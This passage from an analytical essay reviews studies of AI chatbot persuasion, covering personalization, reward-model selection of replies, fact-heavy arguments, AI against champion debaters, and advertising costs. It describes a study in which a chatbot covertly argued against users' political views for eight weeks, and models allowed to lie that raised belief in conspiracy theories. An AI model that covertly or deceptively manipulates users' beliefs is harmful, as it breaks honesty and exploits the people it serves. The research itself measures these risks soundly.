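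A reward model can also only choose among the replies the chatbot writes. If they all make nearly the same argument, even perfect knowledge of the person won't help much. This may be why Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues found a much larger advantage when they used a single trait to choose among finished video advertisements, which probably differed more than a dozen drafts of the same chat reply do. A persuader might therefore gain more by having the chatbot write very different arguments before choosing one.

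The third explanation is that a generic message is already close to the best one for most people. Margetts made a related point when she said that her study with Hackenburg showed how persuasive GPT-4's best untargeted message was. The donation experiments also fit this explanation. Mismatched posts did worse in some cases, so the participants can't all have responded identically. But a generic post can avoid the religious or political language that puts some readers off, and may lose little by doing so.

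None of these experiments measured the most that personalization could add, so they can't rule out a much better message that nobody found. The British experiments make it unlikely that a few facts and a written explanation could easily produce a large gain. They are weaker evidence about what a model could do with a detailed history of what has changed someone's mind before.

### Conversations are already personal

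The figure of 0.43 points may also greatly understate the value of knowing a person's reasons, because people in the comparison group talked to a chatbot too and could tell it why they disagreed. Suppose Ana writes in the survey that she opposes a tax because it would hurt small businesses. The personalized chatbot is given this reason at the start, but the other one may get it from her first reply and then argue about small businesses as well. The experiment measures the value of knowing Ana's reasons before the conversation.

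*Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for persuasive dialogue, includes examples of a model adapting its argument to cues in the conversation, without needing a profile of the person. In one, the other speaker complains that a protest blocks traffic and bothers friends. The model infers that practical points will work better than abstract principles, and shifts its argument to the concrete effects of protest. In another, it responds to the words "lab tech" by adopting a more scientific way of separating metaphor from reality.

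The best-known experiment on changing beliefs with a chatbot relied on this kind of tailoring. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and explain what evidence convinced them, and a language model then argued against that evidence. Caffier and colleagues report that these conversations reduced belief by about 20 percent among 2,190 believers, and that the effect lasted two months. Conspiracy theories are especially suited to this approach because people can believe the same one for different reasons. Explaining the shadows in the moon landing photographs would do little to persuade someone who thinks the landing was faked because of the flag. But the overall reduction doesn't show how much came from answering each person's reasons and how much from presenting good evidence in general.

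In the experiment on genetically modified food, too, the chatbot had some information about participants even in the group without personalization. Before the conversation, every participant chose their main concerns from economic, ecological, health and moral ones, and the chatbot began with those. Xi and colleagues therefore measured the effect of giving it more information.

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how much tailoring during a conversation might add to persuasion. Some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of talking to the model. The conversations were more persuasive than the messages by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. Responding to what people say may explain part of this difference, but conversations also take longer and leave room for more arguments. Unless some other feature of conversation makes it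 less persuasive, this kind of tailoring could have added at most about 3 to 4 points. That maximum is still seven or eight times the gain from personal information. However, in what Hackenburg and colleagues describe as a smaller study, Argyle and co-authors found that interacting with an AI was not much more persuasive than reading a generic message.

Tailoring during the conversation can't be the whole reason for the small gain. Hackenburg and Margetts also found no advantage for tailored messages, even though their untailored messages couldn't be adjusted in response to the reader. But their data were more limited and their estimate was less precise.

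To measure how much it helps to answer a person's own reasons, researchers could randomly assign the chatbot to either reply to those reasons or give the strongest general arguments at the same length. Having the chatbot answer someone else's reasons would be a less useful comparison, because people would notice that the replies didn't address what they had said and might resent it, as readers of mismatched appeals seem to.

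Learning about someone during a conversation also takes time that the persuader could spend arguing. In the British experiments, models told to draw out the participant's views before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing, were 1.5 points less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the person's moral values were 0.8 points less persuasive. The personalized models in these experiments had people's written reasons from the start, so they could skip the questions, as could a persuader who already knew Ana's reasons. On average, those reasons and the other information they had added less than half a point.

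## What else limits persuasion

In the British experiments, other changes to the chatbots increased persuasion much more than personal information did. The table lists the gains, in percentage points, that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.4 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of commercial models | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power for training | 1.6 |
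| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of open-weight models | 2.3 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |

Apart from personal information, only conversations and reward models let a chatbot respond to what a particular person says. The other changes make it more persuasive to people in general.

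### Facts and evidence

Each chatbot followed one of eight randomly chosen instructions, such as to tell stories or to appeal to the person's moral values. The instruction to supply facts and evidence was the most persuasive, with an effect of 10.6 points, 27 percent more than the 8.3 points for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

The researchers also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Instructions that led to more claims persuaded people more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Across all the conditions, which also varied the model and its training, information density explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effects. Among commercial models it explained 75 percent. These figures compare how well three statistical models predict people's final opinions:

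share explained = (R² with claims − R² without) / (R² with full details of the condition − R² without)

R² is the share of the variance in opinions that a model explains. The 44 percent is therefore a share of the differences between conditions, not of the much larger differences between people.

The 27 percent gain is a causal result, because each chatbot's instruction was assigned at random. The 44 percent figure is partly correlational, because nobody assigned the number of claims. An instruction to use facts may also make a chatbot write longer replies or sound more confident, and either could be the reason people are persuaded. Differences between models are even harder to interpret. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, but OpenAI had also changed it in other ways that outsiders can't see.

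*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling them to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting the theories. Most conspiracy theories have little accurate evidence behind them, so this instruction probably removed most of the arguments a chatbot could make for them. It may also have made the chatbot sound less confident.

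The strongest evidence against the importance of information comes from *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026). In two experiments with 19,145 people, the researchers gave seven newer models the same instruction about facts and found no overall gain in persuasion. The instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok but made OpenAI's models less persuasive. GPT-4.1 increased support for its side by 12.7 percentage points with the instruction and 17.1 points with a plain one. Perhaps some newer models already use plenty of facts, and asking for more displaces something else that works.

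Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate the conversations for ten strategies. Using sources and numbers had no detectable association with how far people's opinions moved, while urging people to take action, such as calling a representative, had the strongest. But a chatbot may wait to urge action until the person already sounds convinced, so the change in opinion may partly cause the urging.

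### Champion debaters and a slower chatbot

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closer to varying the amount of information directly. They recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy issues, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They then tried to persuade members of the public in text conversations, without the public being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

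The AI models were more persuasive than the debaters by 4.6 points, with a confidence interval from 3.1 to 6.1. Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed them how far each of their conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have said at any point. The AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points.

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. In another condition, the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6 points.

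Because people were randomly assigned to the faster or slower AI, the experiment shows that message length and speed together cause a large part of the AI's persuasiveness. The number of turns can't explain the difference, since both versions averaged about six and a half. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of speed, or the effect of claims from that of everything else in a long message. The slower AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, but it also had less room for explanations and examples, and people enjoyed talking to it less. Long, rapid replies may also give people less opportunity to think of objections.

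One comparison suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies that they made between four and five afterward. The slower AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen better claims or presented them better. The AI also had no advantage from typing speed in this condition, while the debaters were slow partly because the rules stopped them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply.

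Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why more claims would persuade more. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might simply make a case look strong. A longer list might also be more likely to include the argument that suits the person. This last possibility matters more than the others to a persuader with a user model.

Suppose each claim independently has a 10 percent chance of being one that matters to the listener. The chance that at least one of n claims does is

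1 − 0.9ⁿ

If each claim had an independent 10 percent chance of mattering to a given person, the chance that at least one would matter is 72 percent for 12 claims and 98 percent for 37. A persuader who knew what mattered to each person would need only one claim. In that case, personal knowledge would be useful to someone who can make only a few points but would add almost nothing for a chatbot that can make 37, even if people differed greatly in what moves them.

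The volume of claims probably doesn't explain why personal information added so little in the earlier British experiments. Conversations there averaged only 5.6 claims. By the same formula, they would include a suitable one just 45 percent of the time, which should have left plenty of room for better choices. Researchers could test whether volume substitutes for personal knowledge by giving personal information to both a fast chatbot and a slow one. If it does, the information should help the slow one more.

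### Learning from real changes of opinion

The reward model that chose replies in the British experiments used a more direct source of knowledge about persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues built it by training a version of GPT-4o to predict, from what the two sides had said so far, how persuasive a conversation would be.

This added 2.32 points to the 7.3-point effect of open-weight models. It made Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Simply training open-weight models to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. Imitation copies everything in a successful conversation, including the parts that didn't contribute to its success.

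The reward model helped commercial models less, by 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for the choice among them to matter much.

The reward model avoids much of the problem with learning about persuasion from forums, where people choose their arguments for reasons the text may not record. A language model's replies depend on the conversation, its instructions and chance, so two people who have said the same things can get different replies for reasons unrelated to any hidden difference between them. The reward model learns from the measured changes in their opinions rather than from predicting what people already think, though it may still credit one reply with the effect of later replies in the same style.

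Most of that knowledge is probably about people in general. The 56,283 training conversations came from an experiment with 29,560 participants, about two per person, far too few to learn which arguments consistently work on someone. The data used for personalization didn't include how the person had responded to other arguments.

The reward model's input includes what the person says, so some of its gain may come from adapting to the individual. Information density explains little of the gain. For open-weight models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points per claim accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. Nobody has established what accounts for the rest.

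### Getting the argument heard

Conversations were more persuasive than a written message from the same model, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5. But the researchers paid people to take part, whereas outside an experiment a persuader first has to get people to listen.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an app with features like ChatGPT's and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of a universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive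 conversation about the policy at the end.

Covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. These figures count neutral answers as opposition, which makes a shift from neutral to mild support look large. On an index of three questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, still a tenfold difference. The open conversation's effect equals about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

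The chatbot had few openings to argue covertly. It raised the policy in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of people never encountered it. After five weeks only a third had encountered it, so the researchers added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to everyone's app.

But lack of exposure explains only part of the small effect. Assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, the average effect on them was

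0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

So failing to reach people halved the effect, and the argument's weakness when it did reach them reduced it by a further factor of five. The sentences about basic income had a median total of 54 words in covert conversations, versus 212 in the open one. Some of the covert conversations' effect may also have worn off before it was measured, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people whose conversations included an opening for the argument in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of hearing it was about 0.14 standard deviations, but this comparison is less reliable because it depends on what people chose to talk about.

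Velez and colleagues also found that people's past conversations predicted well how often they would hear the argument, but not whose opinions it would change. They replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks with the covert instruction added and counted how often the chatbot would have used it. The third of people with the highest counts went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the lowest, but their opinions didn't move more.

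The researchers also asked people who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their usual chatbot. The study's chatbot still had little influence, even though it was familiar to its users and had some information about them. No group used a chatbot without personal information, so this result doesn't show that such information was useless.

A company could argue more often or more forcefully, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with this restrained approach, people were somewhat more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. It might be easier to persuade people on a less familiar issue, but basic income was already fairly favorable for persuasion because many Americans have no firm opinion on it, and it comes up more naturally than abortion or immigration in conversations about work and money.

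### The cost of an audience

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates what it would cost to find people willing to talk to a chatbot. Recruiting unpaid participants through advertisements on Meta's platforms cost $3.68 per conversation, including the cost of running the chatbot. If a conversation raises support by 5 percentage points, roughly the effect measured about a month later in the paper's survey experiment, a persuader needs 20 conversations, costing $74, for each additional supporter. Paying people a dollar to talk reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through a survey company reduced it to $48.

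They estimated $100 per additional supporter for ordinary video advertisements, but this depends heavily on one assumption. Twelve academics and campaign practitioners guessed how large the effects of advertisements would be outside a survey, where people needn't pay attention. The median guess was 14 percent of the survey effect, and the lowest was 1 percent. Chen and colleagues used the lowest. With advertising at 5 cents per view, the two assumptions give

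$0.05 / (0.05 × 0.01) = $100

$0.05 / (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7

They assumed no such reduction for chatbots, although people who reply to an advertisement may engage less than paid survey participants. With the median guess, advertisements would be much cheaper than chatbots. Newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements in the later benchmark, so they would narrow the gap, but probably not close it.

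Getting enough people to talk to the chatbot is also a problem. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 additional supporters.

The number of people a campaign persuades is roughly the number it reaches multiplied by the average effect on each. Doubling the share who agree to talk would therefore help as much as doubling the effect of each conversation. A user model could help increase that share by predicting who will respond to an invitation, which doesn't require knowing what changes minds. Since personal information increased the effect of conversations by only about 5 percent, it may be more useful for finding willing listeners. Velez and colleagues suspect that the people most willing to discuss politics are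 also the hardest to persuade, which would make the gain smaller.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the large effects in studies haven't carried over to the real world. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) says only that they may be harder to reproduce there than the studies suggest. The lack of visible effects is weak evidence by itself, because a campaign that moved opinion by a point or two would be hard to detect without an experiment. The eight-week trial is better evidence, though it covers only one issue and one covert strategy.

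### How long the effect lasts

Persuasion can also fade as people forget or reconsider. In the first British study, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. That is substantial for one short conversation, but a persuader who needs a majority on election day would lose more than half of the initial gain from conversations held a month earlier.

The contests with expert persuaders had a longer follow-up, a median of about ten months for the debaters' part of the research. Across the three studies of political opinions, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4. Only the AI's remaining effect was detectable. In a separate study of charitable giving, the AI initially raised 14.7 pence more per person, out of a possible pound, than professional canvassers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new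 donation about four and a half months later.

Repetition might counteract this, but eight weeks of brief covert mentions did not. The weekly surveys in that experiment gave no clear sign that the effect was building up. Repeated open conversations could work better, if people were willing to have them.

### Whether personal knowledge could still help

Hackenburg and colleagues take the small gain from personalization as support for theories in which people differ little in how they respond to messages. The success of general methods doesn't prove this, because they could work well even if people differed a great deal. Similarly, a drug can help most patients even when a test for choosing between drugs would be useful.

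Knowledge of what persuades a particular person also hasn't been tested as fully as knowledge of what persuades people in general. The reward model learned what works in general from tens of thousands of measured changes of opinion, but its training data didn't include dozens of measurements for any one person. Personalized chatbots were given people's views and reasons, but not which arguments had persuaded them before. In the bookstore experiment, students' repeated reactions to sales pitches revealed differences between them that personality questionnaires largely missed.

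A chatbot that talks to someone every day could collect similar information. It would have to try different kinds of argument at random, across many subjects, and measure the person's opinion each time. Asking so often might annoy people or make them suspicious. If the chatbot guessed their opinions from conversation instead, it could mistake politeness for agreement. The information would also be useful only if the kinds of argument that persuade a person on one subject tend to persuade them on others. Experiments on political opinions have not established this.

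This kind of personal knowledge should matter most where a persuader can say little, as in an advertisement or a passing remark, because a chatbot with a willing listener can try many arguments. But Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from tailoring single messages, though they had limited data about each person. Even if knowing each person better had doubled the effect of every covert mention of basic income, eight weeks of these mentions would have moved opinion by about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.
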